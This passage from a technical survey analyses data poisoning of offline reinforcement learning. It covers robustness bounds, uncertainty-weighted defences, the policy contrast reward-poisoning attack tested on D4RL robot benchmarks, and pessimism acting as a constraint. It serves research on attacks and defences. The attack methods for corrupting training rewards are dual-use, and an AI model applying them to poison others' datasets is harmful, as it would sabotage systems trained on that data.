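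The square root appears because robust regression has a weaker guarantee when coverage is partial. With full coverage, the regression estimates every weight to within about ε/ξ. Without it, the regression only guarantees that the squared error, averaged over the dataset, is on the order of ε. A pair that makes up a share p of the data contributes p times its own squared error to this average, so its error could be as large as √(ε/p). But in a tabular problem with rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker can shift a pair's average reward by at most ε/p. For ε = 0.01, these two limits compare as follows.

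| Pair's share of the data | Largest possible shift in its average reward, ε/p | Error that the guarantee allows for, √(ε/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |

The penalty is too large for well-covered pairs because it has to cover the allowed error. An earlier penalty for online learning, equal to εH/p in the tabular case, would be tighter there. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a simulation with three features, a million samples and ε = 0.01. The earlier penalty stayed close to the largest possible error when coverage was good but grew sharply as one direction became rare. Their penalty stayed bounded throughout but was looser when coverage was good. Since neither was tight everywhere, the square root may reflect the proof method rather than a real limit. They leave this as an open problem.

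### Why a learner can't adapt to an unknown ε

The penalty for partial coverage contains the contamination fraction ε, so the user has to know ε or a good upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement, using a two-armed bandit (a problem with a single choice between two options).

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 tuples with rewards of 0 or 1. Arm 1 appears in 200 of them and has 150 ones, an average of 0.75. Arm 2 appears in the other 800 and averages 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better by 0.25. But if ε = 0.1, an attacker may have altered 100 tuples. The attacker could have changed 100 of arm 1's zeros to ones, leaving only 50 real ones and a true mean of 0.25. Arm 2 would then be better by 0.25.

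A learner that approaches the best policy whenever it has enough clean data must choose arm 1 here, because the data may well be clean. If the data are poisoned, it loses 0.25. The loss is larger when arm 1 is rarer. If arm 1 appears in only 100 tuples and all of them have a reward of 1, its true mean could be 1 or 0, and the same learner loses 0.5 if the data are poisoned. The theorem generalizes this example. For any ε up to 1/2, a learner whose loss vanishes on clean data loses at least 0.5 in some environment with a probability of at least 1/4.

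The loss occurs even though the dataset covers the right choice well. In the poisoned case, that choice is arm 2, which makes up 80% of the data in the first version and has a concentrability coefficient of only 1.25. A learner that assumes ε = 0.1 can choose arm 2 by subtracting the largest possible shift, ε/p, from each average, which gives 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for arm 1 and 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 for arm 2. However, if the data were clean, this choice loses 0.25. The upper bound for partial coverage allows for this loss because it is weaker for comparison policies with poor coverage, such as choosing arm 1, which has a coefficient of 5.

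An offline learner can't keep trying arm 1 until the altered rewards are a small share of the total, as an online learner could, so its user has to decide how much corruption to guard against. The theorem applies only to algorithms whose loss vanishes on clean data. A practical algorithm that applies a fixed amount of pessimism however much data it gets may not meet this condition, because its caution can keep causing loss even on clean data.

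### Counting the total corruption

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures the attacker's budget by the total corruption ζ instead of the contamination fraction. At each recorded step, the attacker can shift the expected reward plus the value of the next state, and ζ is the sum of the sizes of these shifts over all steps of all n episodes. The attacker acts while the data are being collected, so a changed state also affects the rest of the episode. The value functions can be non-linear.

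They scale rewards so that no episode's return exceeds 1. In the linear case with good coverage, the poisoning adds a term of order

$$\frac{d\,\zeta}{n}$$

to the loss. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even for learners that know ζ. If n = 1,000 and d = 50, the term stays below 1, the largest possible return, only when ζ is below about 20.

This term is linear in the amount of corruption, whereas the bound for partial coverage above contains a square root. However, the final form of the result requires a well-explored dataset, which in the linear case means that the data vary in every feature direction, as with full coverage. The bound therefore doesn't establish whether the square root is necessary under partial coverage.

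The algorithm gives less weight to samples from poorly covered regions. It divides each sample's squared error in the regression by

$$\sigma_i^{2}=\max\!\Big(1,\ \frac{u_i}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where uᵢ measures how uncertain the learner is about sample i given the rest of the data, and α is a constant. The uncertainty depends on the weights and the weights on the uncertainty, so the algorithm recomputes them until they settle to within a factor of two.

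In a table, ignoring a regularization term, uᵢ is 1/√m, where m is the sum of the weights of the pair's samples. If α = 0.05, a pair with 400 or more samples keeps full weight. For a pair with 40 samples, each sample gets a weight of 1/10, so together they count as 4. The pair's average reward stays the same because its samples are weighted equally, but the pessimistic penalty, which is proportional to 1/√m, rises from about 0.16 to 0.5 times a constant. In general, the penalty for a rare pair with k samples becomes proportional to 1/(αk). Ye and colleagues set α in proportion to 1/ζ, so the penalty is proportional to ζ/k. This is also the most that a total change of ζ can shift an average of k samples, which is why the bound can be linear in ζ.

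The algorithm still needs to know ζ. When ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest setting α in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the loss on the same order as with clean data as long as ζ is at most on the order of √n. In their experiments, they instead tuned the weighting strength separately for each task.

### Experiments with uncertainty weighting

The practical version, called UWMSG, trains ten value networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It computes the weights once per update and doesn't iterate. Ye and colleagues compared it with MSG, the same algorithm without the weights, and with EDAC and SAC-N, two other offline algorithms with ensembles of value networks. They used a medium dataset for HalfCheetah and medium-replay datasets for Walker2d and Hopper, and altered the rewards or next states of 10% to 30% of the tuples.

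Over all 12 combinations of robot and attack, the average return was 2,213 for UWMSG, 1,084 for MSG, 630 for EDAC and 607 for SAC-N. These are raw returns, so HalfCheetah has more influence on the averages than the other two robots. The table shows five of the combinations, each averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot and attack | Tuples changed | Estimated ζ | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
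| HalfCheetah, random rewards | 20% | 5,990,000 | 7,300 | 4,340 | 7,128 | 7,358 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial rewards | 20% | 599,000 | 1,017 | 243 | −127 | −56 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial next states | 30% | 360,000 | 4,144 | −87 | 374 | −247 |
| Hopper, random rewards | 20% | 2,410,000 | 2,021 | 1,600 | 108 | 179 |
| Hopper, adversarial rewards | 10% | 201,000 | 751 | 651 | 29 | 112 |

The weighting clearly helps, but attacks with a higher ζ don't always do more harm. On HalfCheetah, the random reward attack had the same ε as the adversarial one and ten times the estimated ζ, yet it did far less harm to all four algorithms. Ye and colleagues estimate ζ by multiplying the number of altered tuples by the scale of the change, which they note is only approximate for rewards. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the bound to rank these two attacks correctly.

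The bound is also too large to be informative. The HalfCheetah dataset has a million tuples, or about 1,000 episodes, so ζ/n for the random attack is about 6,000 in raw return. With only two features, the term dζ/n would be about 12,000, which is more than any return in the table. Three of the four algorithms still kept returns above 7,000.

The reward attacks also differ from the one in the lower-bound proof because they don't make the good policy impossible to identify. The random attack replaces the rewards of randomly chosen tuples with noise that averages zero, so with 20% of tuples altered, the expected reward everywhere becomes 0.8 times its true value. The adversarial attack on HalfCheetah multiplies the rewards of a random 20% of tuples by −3, which leaves 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 times the true value. Both attacks preserve the ranking of policies by expected return, so a learner with enough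 data to average out the changes would still find the best policy.

The damage must therefore come from how the algorithms learn from limited data. One possible reason is that shrinking the rewards to a fifth makes pessimism suited to the original rewards five times as strong by comparison. Noise probably matters too, because random rewards alone ruined EDAC and SAC-N on Hopper.

Ye and colleagues also found that MSG's scores under random rewards on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 3,959, almost as large as their average, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. EDAC and SAC-N sometimes improved at first and then collapsed, perhaps because errors in the value estimates took time to build up. A bound that depends only on ζ, n and d can't account for either effect. UWMSG's performance fell as the share of altered tuples rose, as the theory predicts, but almost any theory of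 poisoning would predict that.

### Sharper bounds since 2023

Some later work reduces the dependence on d or H, but has other drawbacks. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) analyses learners that fit a model of the environment, and its upper and lower bounds on the effect of corruption differ by only a factor of H.

Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study environments in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. The attacker may corrupt a fraction ε of whole episodes. Under partial coverage, the poisoning term in their bound is on the order of H³√(sκε), compared with H³√(dκε) for the earlier algorithm under the same scaling. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the new term is about 32 times smaller. This is consistent with the lower bound of dHε because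 the hard environments in that proof use all d features to describe their transitions.

However, the new bound relies on a regression method that searches for the best subset of features, and this search is computationally intractable in general. With an efficient regression method, the √ε in the bound becomes the fourth root of ε, which is 0.32 instead of 0.1 when ε = 0.01. Even then, another step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution. The learner also still needs ε as an input.

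Tran and colleagues found that the form of pessimism also matters. Value iteration subtracts a penalty from every state-action pair, and when the relevant features are unknown, that penalty has to be large enough for the worst subset of features. Their algorithm avoids this with a form of pessimism similar to that of ATAC and PSPI, which only has to underestimate the current policy's value at the start of the episode, not the value of every state-action pair. Their analysis is therefore closer to practical algorithms than the one for value iteration, but it doesn't cover them directly because it requires linear features and robust regression.

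Some of these theorems also require very large datasets. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues as a component for learning from human preferences. For linear environments, its proof requires on the order of H^{3/2}d⁵/ε³ samples. With H = 10, d = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to several agents and relies on the same kind of robust regression guarantee.

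### What a worst case implies for one dataset and one network

Because of the lower bound, no algorithm can have a guarantee better than order dHε across all linear environments. No algorithm can both have a loss that vanishes on all clean data and resist an unknown amount of poisoning under partial coverage. If a paper reports a method that is robust without performing worse on clean data, either the method exploits something specific about the data or the experiments didn't include the attack that would reveal the tradeoff.

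The bound implies much less about practical cases such as CQL trained on Hopper's medium dataset. The hard environment contains a rare action that is much better than all the others, and its value cannot be inferred from the other data. In a robot simulation, similar actions in similar states often have similar consequences, so a network can use neighbouring samples to evaluate a suspicious one. This generalization can also spread errors from altered samples to clean ones. The theorem covers neither effect, because in a tabular setting each state-action pair's reward is independent of the others.

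It isn't clear what d would be for a neural network. The networks in the experiments by Ye and colleagues have 256 units per layer. If we treated the last layer as the features, dε would reach 1 at a contamination fraction of about 0.4%, and robust learning would be impossible in the worst case. Yet UWMSG did well on HalfCheetah with random changes to 20% of the rewards. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the attack was not the worst one and the network learns its features during training, with no guarantee that rewards and transitions are linear in them.

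The choice of optimizer can also change the outcome, even when the data and attack are the same. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained IQL and RIQL, a variant of IQL designed for corrupted data, with an optimizer that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the network's weights change slightly. Both algorithms did better on corrupted D4RL data than with their original optimizers, under random and adversarial corruption. A minimax lower bound applies to all of these learners, so we can't use it to tell which will do better.

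## A guarantee against unknown pessimistic learners, and its test

Ma and colleagues can prove which policy their learner will output because they can reproduce every step of its calculation, but someone who posts a poisoned dataset online usually doesn't know who will download it or which algorithm they will train. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) claim an attack guarantee for this situation in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, originally titled *Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker changes only rewards and makes a single assumption about how well the learner works, but needs the whole dataset, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

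### The assumption and the theorems

The assumption concerns the learner's slack. Let R be the reward function behind the dataset and J_R(π) the return of a policy π under it. A learner is δ-efficient if the policy π̂ that it outputs satisfies

$$J_{R}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu} J_{R}(\pi)-\delta$$

for some small δ. The reasoning is that people only use offline algorithms that work on clean data, and that pessimistic algorithms all aim at roughly this result, whatever their methods. Existing theoretical guarantees for these algorithms rest on very different assumptions, so Xu and colleagues chose one simple condition to stand in for all of them.

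The attacker invents a reward function R̂ and overwrites every recorded reward with R̂(s, a). The states, actions and next states remain the same, so the poisoned dataset is exactly what someone would have collected in an environment with the same dynamics and the reward function R̂. The basic theorem is that an efficient learner should therefore output a policy whose return under R̂ is within δ of the best supported policy's. The attacker doesn't need to know which efficient learner will be used, and only has to design a reward function under which the near-best policies have low true returns. The size of the attack is measured by the gap between R̂(s, a) and the recorded reward, and the attacker can compute both the largest gap and the sum of all gaps before anyone trains on the data.

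Another theorem specifies which reward functions work. Given a target level V, call a supported policy good if its true return is at least V and bad if it is lower. The attack succeeds if there is a bad policy π₁ such that, for every good policy π₂,

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)\ >\ J_{\hat R}(\pi_2)+\delta.$$

The proof is that if this contrast condition holds, every good policy falls more than δ short of the best supported return under R̂, so an efficient learner can't output any of them.

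Replacing +δ with −δ in the inequality gives a necessary condition. This holds because, if the learner ends up with a bad policy, that policy's return under R̂ is at most δ below that of any good policy, so it can serve as π₁. When δ = 0, the two conditions coincide. Otherwise, whether the attack works in the band of width 2δ between them depends on the learner.

The simplest attack inverts every reward, so that R̂ = −R. The policy with the highest return under −R is the one with the lowest true return, so an efficient learner's true return is at most

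$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu} J_R(\pi)+\delta.$$

No other attack of this kind has a lower guaranteed cap, but this one requires large changes to the rewards. The largest single change is twice the largest absolute reward, and the changes total twice the sum of all absolute rewards.

### An example with three policies

Suppose the data support three policies, the target level V is 50, and the attacker's reward function changes their apparent returns as follows.

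| Policy | True return | Return under the poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 60 |

A learner with a slack of 5 has to output a policy that returns at least 55 under the poisoned rewards. Only C does, so the learner's true return is 20 and the attack succeeds. A learner with a slack of 15 only has to reach 45, so it may output A and keep its true return of 100. The attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it still could, because this learner may also choose C. If the attacker had raised C only to 30, this learner could not have chosen it, because the necessary condition would no longer hold.

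The guarantee for these three policies holds for any slack below 10. Full inversion would give them apparent returns of −100, −80 and −20, and the guarantee would then hold for any slack below 60.

This calculation is too favourable to the attacker if the data also support random mixtures, as the cart's dataset does. Consider a policy that follows A with probability p and C otherwise. Its true return is 20 + 80p and its poisoned return is 60 − 10p. With a slack of 5, the learner may choose p = 0.5, which gives a true return of 60, above the attacker's target of V = 50. For slacks δ up to 10, the attacker can only guarantee that the true return is at most 20 + 8δ, so guaranteeing the target requires a slack of at most 3.75.

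The factor of 8 is the true gap between A and C (80) divided by the poisoned gap (10). Full inversion keeps the gaps the same size, so its factor is 1. An attack that alters the data less by putting the bad policy only slightly ahead therefore depends much more on the learner being precise than full inversion does.

Mixtures matter even for a learner that always outputs deterministic policies, because Xu and colleagues measure an attack by the expected return over the randomness in training. A learner whose slack is 5 only on average over its training runs could output A in half of them and C in the other half, and its average true return would again be 60.

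### How large the budget has to be

The theorems give the size of an attack but not how large it must be to succeed. The contrast condition implies a minimum for the largest change to any reward. To overtake A, policy C has to gain more than 80 + δ relative to it. If no reward changes by more than b, no policy's return changes by more than b/(1 − γ), so the gap between the two returns changes by at most 2b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, b must therefore be greater than 0.425. The lower bound by Ma and colleagues has the same form.

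The minimum for the total change depends on coverage. If the attacker changes the rewards by an average of c per tuple, the return of a policy π changes by at most

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\,c,$$

where C(π) is its concentrability coefficient. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the return of a policy with a coefficient of 2 can move by at most 2, and that of a policy with a coefficient of 20 by at most 20. Rare policies are therefore cheap to promote. But they are also the ones that a pessimistic learner is least willing to choose. The attacker needs a bad policy that is rare enough to be affordable and common enough that the unknown learner treats it as supported.

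### Gaps in the argument

The assumption refers to the true reward function R, but the theorems apply it to R̂. A learner that does well on clean data may not do well on poisoned data. In the benchmark tasks, the true reward mostly depends on how the robot moves and varies smoothly, while one invented by the attacker can change sharply between similar actions, so a network trained for the same number of steps may fit it badly. The proofs work if the learner has small slack for every reward function the attacker might use, but this is a much stronger requirement, and good scores on clean benchmarks don't establish it.

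Online learning has a firmer basis for the same kind of argument. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if a small enough attack can succeed against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss per episode tends to zero. Theorists have proved that specific algorithms are no-regret for whole classes of reward functions, including invented ones. An online learner's average slack shrinks towards zero because it keeps collecting data, whereas an offline learner's slack may stay large however long it trains, because its dataset is fixed.

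The assumption also doesn't require the data to support the learner's policy. It only sets a minimum return. Suppose a fourth policy, D, is unsupported and has a true return of 90 and a return of 58 under R̂. A learner with a slack of 5 may output D, because 58 is above the required 55. The attack then fails even though the contrast condition holds for every supported policy. In their discussion of pessimism, Xu and colleagues say that algorithms should not output unsupported policies. The proofs of both conditions need this requirement, but the formal assumption omits it. Full inversion is an exception because a policy's return under −R is high only if its true return is low, whether or not the data support the policy. The cap therefore applies to D as well.

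Both problems are easy to fix in theory by assuming that the learner always outputs a supported policy and has small slack for every relevant reward function. A harder problem is that the theorems treat all learners as if they had the same Π_μ and δ.

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL implement pessimism differently, so they may treat different policies as supported. Suppose a strict learner rules out C in the example. It then chooses between A and B, which look equally good, and its true return is at least 80. A more permissive learner might count D as supported. D's poisoned return is 58, so this learner would be guaranteed to choose C only if the slack were below 2. The same poisoned dataset could therefore satisfy the contrast condition for one learner and violate it for another. Xu and colleagues measure neither Π_μ nor δ for any algorithm, so a user can't check whether the guarantee covers a particular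 case.

The inconsistent notation for the budget is a smaller problem, because the costs in the theorems only make sense if the budget limits the largest change.

### The policy contrast attack

An attacker can steer an online learner away from good states so that it never learns their value. In the offline setting, the attacker changes only the rewards, so the good trajectories stay in the dataset and the attacker has to make them look bad.

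The policy contrast attack does this by approximating the contrast condition. The attacker trains a bad policy by running an offline algorithm on the dataset with inverted rewards, and also trains several good policies that act differently from one another. The attacker then raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the good policies'.

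Because the contrast condition refers to every good supported policy, it matters whether the attacker has missed any. Xu and colleagues prove a partial result. If a supported policy's actions differ from those of every collected policy by more than a set distance in every state, its true return is less than δ above that of the last policy collected. This holds because the attacker penalizes actions close to those of the policies already found before each new training run. The supported policy avoids all these penalties, so if it were much better than the last one collected, the learner would have found something better in that run.

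However, the theorem covers few policies. It doesn't apply to a policy that agrees with a collected policy in even one state out of a thousand, although the attack lowers that policy's reward only in that state. Most good policies probably agree with a collected policy in at least one state, so the theorem can't establish that the attack's reward function satisfies the contrast condition, and the attack's success has to be measured.

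### Measured damage on D4RL

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on D4RL datasets with IQL, CQL and TD3+BC. The attacker and the learner always used different algorithms, so the attacker had no knowledge of the learner. They compared the attack with random inversion, which flips the sign of the reward in randomly chosen tuples.

Both attacks had the budget needed to randomly invert 30% of the rewards. The largest allowed change to any one reward was twice the largest absolute reward, and the total allowed change was about 60% of the sum of all absolute rewards. This budget is large compared with the vehicle experiment by Ma and colleagues, where the total change was only 0.26% of the sum of the clean rewards, although their attacker knew the learner exactly.

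The budget implies only a minimum for the contamination fraction ε, the share of tuples altered, because the contrast attack can spread its changes over many tuples. For an attack that uses the full budget, that minimum is 0.3 times the ratio of the average absolute reward to the largest absolute reward. If the average were half the largest, ε would be at least 0.15.

The scores below are averages over five training runs, and higher scores mean the learner kept more of its performance. Full inversion isn't limited to the budget of the other two attacks and makes a total change about 3.3 times as large.

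| Dataset | Clean data | Random inversion, 30% | Policy contrast | Full inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 105.9 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 95.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 80.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

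The contrast attack did serious damage on the two medium-replay datasets. IQL, for example, lost 48 points on Walker2d's medium-replay data. Losses on the other datasets were smaller. TD3+BC lost 15 points on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, CQL lost 9 on Walker2d's medium data, and the loss on HalfCheetah's expert data was less than 2 points.

These scores probably understate the damage a little, because Xu and colleagues report the best policy from the last ten checkpoints of each run, while their theorems concern the expected return of the policy the learner outputs. A user who can't test policies in the environment couldn't tell which checkpoint was best.

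Random inversion did more damage than the contrast attack on one dataset, Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score was 25.1 under random inversion and 30.3 under the contrast attack. On the other five, it lowered the learners' scores by an average of only 2.7 points, compared with 19.5 for the contrast attack. Full inversion did the most damage on every dataset, as expected from its larger budget, but on three of them it also did more damage per unit of change than the contrast attack. The contrast attack used 30% of full inversion's total change but caused only 11% to 27% of its loss on HalfCheetah's two datasets and Hopper's medium-expert data. On the other three datasets, it caused between 60% and 65%.

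Most of the results for random inversion are easy to explain. As with the reward attacks by Ye and colleagues on HalfCheetah, the ranking of policies stays the same, because inverting a random 30% of the rewards only shrinks the expected reward to 0.4 times its true value. The ranking reverses only when the attacker inverts more than half. This fits a remark by Xu and colleagues that learners usually do almost as well as on clean data if the attack inverts fewer than 50% of the rewards. (They found no strong guarantee for this attack.)

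Hopper's medium-replay data are the exception, and they provide a rough measure of slack. Random inversion lowered the learner's score there by 60 points, although the policy the learner found on clean data still had a much higher expected return under the altered rewards. Inversion shrinks all differences to 0.4 times their size, so the learner fell at least 24 points short of that policy under the altered rewards. If the data support that policy, as one would expect, the learner's slack on these altered data was at least 24 points. This figure is approximate because it is based on undiscounted scores, while the theorems use discounted returns. Even so, many attacks that put a bad policy only slightly ahead would fail against a learner with that much slack.

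### Full inversion as a test of the theorem

The full-inversion results test the theory most directly. The attacker doesn't have to find a bad policy or guess which good policies matter, and the proof holds even if the learner's policy isn't a supported policy. The cap can be wrong for a learner only if that learner's slack on the inverted rewards is larger than assumed.

The results agree with the theorem most clearly on varied data, where optimizing the false rewards led the learners to very poor policies. TD3+BC scored 13.1 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, far below the policies that collected the data. On both medium-replay datasets, the learners scored close to 0, the score of a random policy.

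With every reward inverted, CQL still scored 67.7 on Walker2d's medium data and 80.9 on HalfCheetah's expert data. These results don't refute the theorem. CQL's slack on the inverted rewards may be large, or the data may contain no bad supported policy, which would make the theorem's cap high. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some information about the slack is available anyway. The policy that collected the data is certainly supported, so the worst supported return can't be higher than that policy's return. If CQL's 67.7 exceeds the score of the collecting policy, the difference is a lower limit on CQL's slack. One could tighten this limit by training several learners on the same inverted data and using the lowest score as an estimate of the worst supported return. A learner that did much better than the lowest one would then have either a large slack or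 a narrower idea of what the data support. (Xu and colleagues did train four learners on one poisoned dataset, in a separate test.)

The results for full inversion also help explain why the contrast attack fell short elsewhere. Full inversion lowered scores below 17 on both medium-expert and both medium-replay datasets, so the learner could produce bad policies from this data. Under the contrast attack, however, scores on the medium-expert datasets stayed at 76 and 82. For a target level of 50 points, for example, either the poisoned rewards didn't satisfy the contrast condition or the learner's slack was too large.

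On HalfCheetah's expert data, the problem probably lies in the attack's first step. The attacker trains the bad policy on inverted rewards, and if that policy still scores about 80, the attacker has no bad policy to promote. The bad policy may also act much like the good ones. Where their actions overlap, the attack raises the reward, on the assumption that such overlap is rare, so on these data it may reward good behaviour.

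### Changing the budget and removing half of the attack

Xu and colleagues also varied the total budget, setting it to the amount random inversion needs to invert 20% or 40% of the rewards. The attack remained effective at the lower budget and did more damage at the higher one. This agrees with the theory, since a larger budget lets the attacker choose from more reward functions.

Lowering the limit on any single change unexpectedly made the attack slightly more effective. They tested this on two randomly chosen datasets, reducing the limit from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1 times the largest absolute reward while holding the total budget fixed. They suggest that smaller changes to each reward leave enough of the budget to alter the apparent returns of more policies. But every attack that stays within the lower limit also stays within the higher one, so the attack at the higher limit can't have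 been the best available. A better attack with the same budget could therefore do more damage than the scores in the table show.

Xu and colleagues used 5 good policies in the main experiments and found similar results with 3, 7, 10 and 15. If missed good policies were the main obstacle, a larger collection should have helped. The extra policies may have been too similar to those already found to help, or the main obstacle may have been the learner's slack.

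The most informative experiment tested each half of the attack separately. In one version, the attacker only lowered the rewards of good policies, and in the other, it only raised those of the bad policy. Both did less damage than the full attack. Xu and colleagues explain that the first version was weaker because the collected set may not include every good policy, so the learner can still find one that was left out.

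The second version's result is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the three-policy example, the attacker could leave A and B at 100 and 80 and raise C to 120. C would then lead by 20, so any learner with a slack below 20 would have to choose it. Xu and colleagues say that, in practice, the learner may fail to find the bad policy and settle on a good one, even when the bad policy has the highest return under the poisoned rewards, because the poisoned reward function is more complicated. This implies that real learners may not satisfy the assumption. A learner that outputs A in the example has a slack of at least 20, however well it did on clean data.

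It also suggests why lowering the rewards of good policies helps. Lowering them changes which policy is best, and also makes the good policies less attractive to a learner that improves its policy step by step and may stop at the first good one it finds. The theorems don't cover this second effect, because they treat training as a single step from dataset to policy.

In a simulator, one could fairly easily measure a learner's slack on poisoned rewards. The poisoned reward function assigns a value to any state and action, so one can run the trained policy and the attacker's bad policy and compare their total poisoned rewards. If the bad policy earns more, the difference is a lower bound on the learner's slack, provided the data support the bad policy. If the trained policy earns more despite having a high true return, the attack has failed to satisfy the contrast condition. This comparison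 would distinguish a weak attack from an imprecise learner, which can't be done from the published scores.

### Later work

There appears to be no independent replication of these scores. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, cites the attack but does not retest it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compare their own attacks with one by Xu and Singh, but that is a different attack, designed for online learners.

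He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, come closest to a comparison. They test an attack on BCQ, CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer with D4RL's medium-expert data, and they cite the work by Xu and colleagues as an example of a method that needs recorded rewards, which many real datasets lack. However, their published comparison covers only different ways of choosing which actions to alter, not the policy contrast attack. Their attacker replaces actions but not rewards, so even a direct comparison of scores would depend on how one equates a changed action with a changed reward.

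## How staying within the data limits reward poisoning

When an attacker inverts every reward, the theorem by Xu and colleagues limits an efficient learner's return to at most that of the worst supported policy plus the learner's slack. A learner that keeps to the supported policies also can't do worse than the worst of them, so the damage depends on how bad the behaviour in the dataset is. If all the supported policies are fairly good, the attack may do little harm even when it works exactly as proved.

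Li and colleagues replaced all the rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. On several of them, offline learners often still found good policies. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC scored higher with negated rewards (91.5) than with the true ones (84.8). Shin, Dragan and Brown had already seen offline learners do well with zero or random rewards, but they suggested an explanation only for expert data.

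### The same attack on two datasets

Suppose the policies that dataset A supports have true returns between 70 and 90, and those that dataset B supports have returns between 0 and 95. If a learner has a slack of 5 and always outputs a supported policy, it gets the following true returns.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 85 to 90 | 90 to 95 |
| Every reward inverted | 70 to 75 | 0 to 5 |

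Fully inverting the rewards drives the learner to the worst supported policy in both cases, and the attack guarantee holds in both. The guarantee implies almost complete failure for B but little for A, where the learner still earns at least 70. If the attacker's target level V is 50, changing A's rewards cannot bring the learner down to it, whatever the budget.

Ignoring slack, training on B gives a return 5 higher than training on A if the rewards are genuine, but 70 lower if someone has inverted them. A therefore has the higher expected return once the probability of inversion exceeds 1 in 15. Li and colleagues similarly conclude, more generally, that diverse data can raise the best return a learner can reach but also make the learner more dependent on the rewards. This goes against the common advice to make offline data as exploratory as possible.

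A user can't read these ranges off a poisoned dataset, because the recorded rewards no longer reveal how good the supported policies are.

### How pessimism becomes a constraint

With negated rewards, the cart's return is −1.8 on the road and −1 on the track, and driving into the field would give +10 instead of −10. An online learner would eventually try the field, get +10 and keep driving into it. An offline learner has no data on the field. If it pessimistically values the field at −20, it takes the track and earns a true return of 1.

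But if the learner values the field at only −0.5, the field looks better than the track. Negating the rewards makes every recorded action look bad, so to stay within the data, the learner must be pessimistic enough to rate unseen actions even lower.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody programmed the constraint into it. Let R̂ be the recorded reward function, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the state-action pair lies outside the data and 0 otherwise. The problem is

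$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{\hat R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=0.$$

The learner maximizes the recorded reward among policies that stay within the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct".

The proof starts from the fact that the dataset determines rewards only for the pairs it contains. Many reward functions agree with R̂ on those pairs and differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues call a learner admissible to degree M if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every such function whose values lie between −M and 1. One of these functions is

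$$\hat R(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a),$$

which charges λ for each step outside the data. A policy that stays within the data never pays the charge. The learner has to do nearly as well as that policy, so it can't pay the charge often either. If λ is larger than anything a policy could gain by leaving the data, the learned policy must almost always stay inside. Inside the data, the charge is zero, so the learner is also close to the best return under R̂.

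For episodes of H steps with recorded rewards between −1 and 1, leaving the data can raise the apparent return by at most 2H, so a penalty slightly above 2H is enough to prevent it. With 1,000 steps, that is about 2,000 times the largest reward. The penalty must be this large because the data can't rule out that a single unseen step leads to high rewards for the rest of the episode. The versions of ATAC and PSPI that Li and colleagues ran put a lower limit on value targets, but it is at least twice as low as the worst return that the recorded rewards allow. The algorithms can therefore rate an unseen action below any recorded behaviour.

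The constraint applies to whole trajectories, which makes it stricter than copying recorded actions. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded trajectories that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions, failed because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a state where the data end. PEVI, a tabular form of value iteration with a penalty for rare pairs, reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward. It gave any trajectory that ended early the lowest possible value, so it chose trajectories that could continue.

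### Positive data bias and the theorem

Staying within the data helps only if the data contain good behaviour. Li and colleagues measure this by the largest true loss that a false reward function can cause while the learner respects the constraint. For exact solutions of the constrained problem, the loss is

$$g=\max_{\hat R}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi)\big],$$

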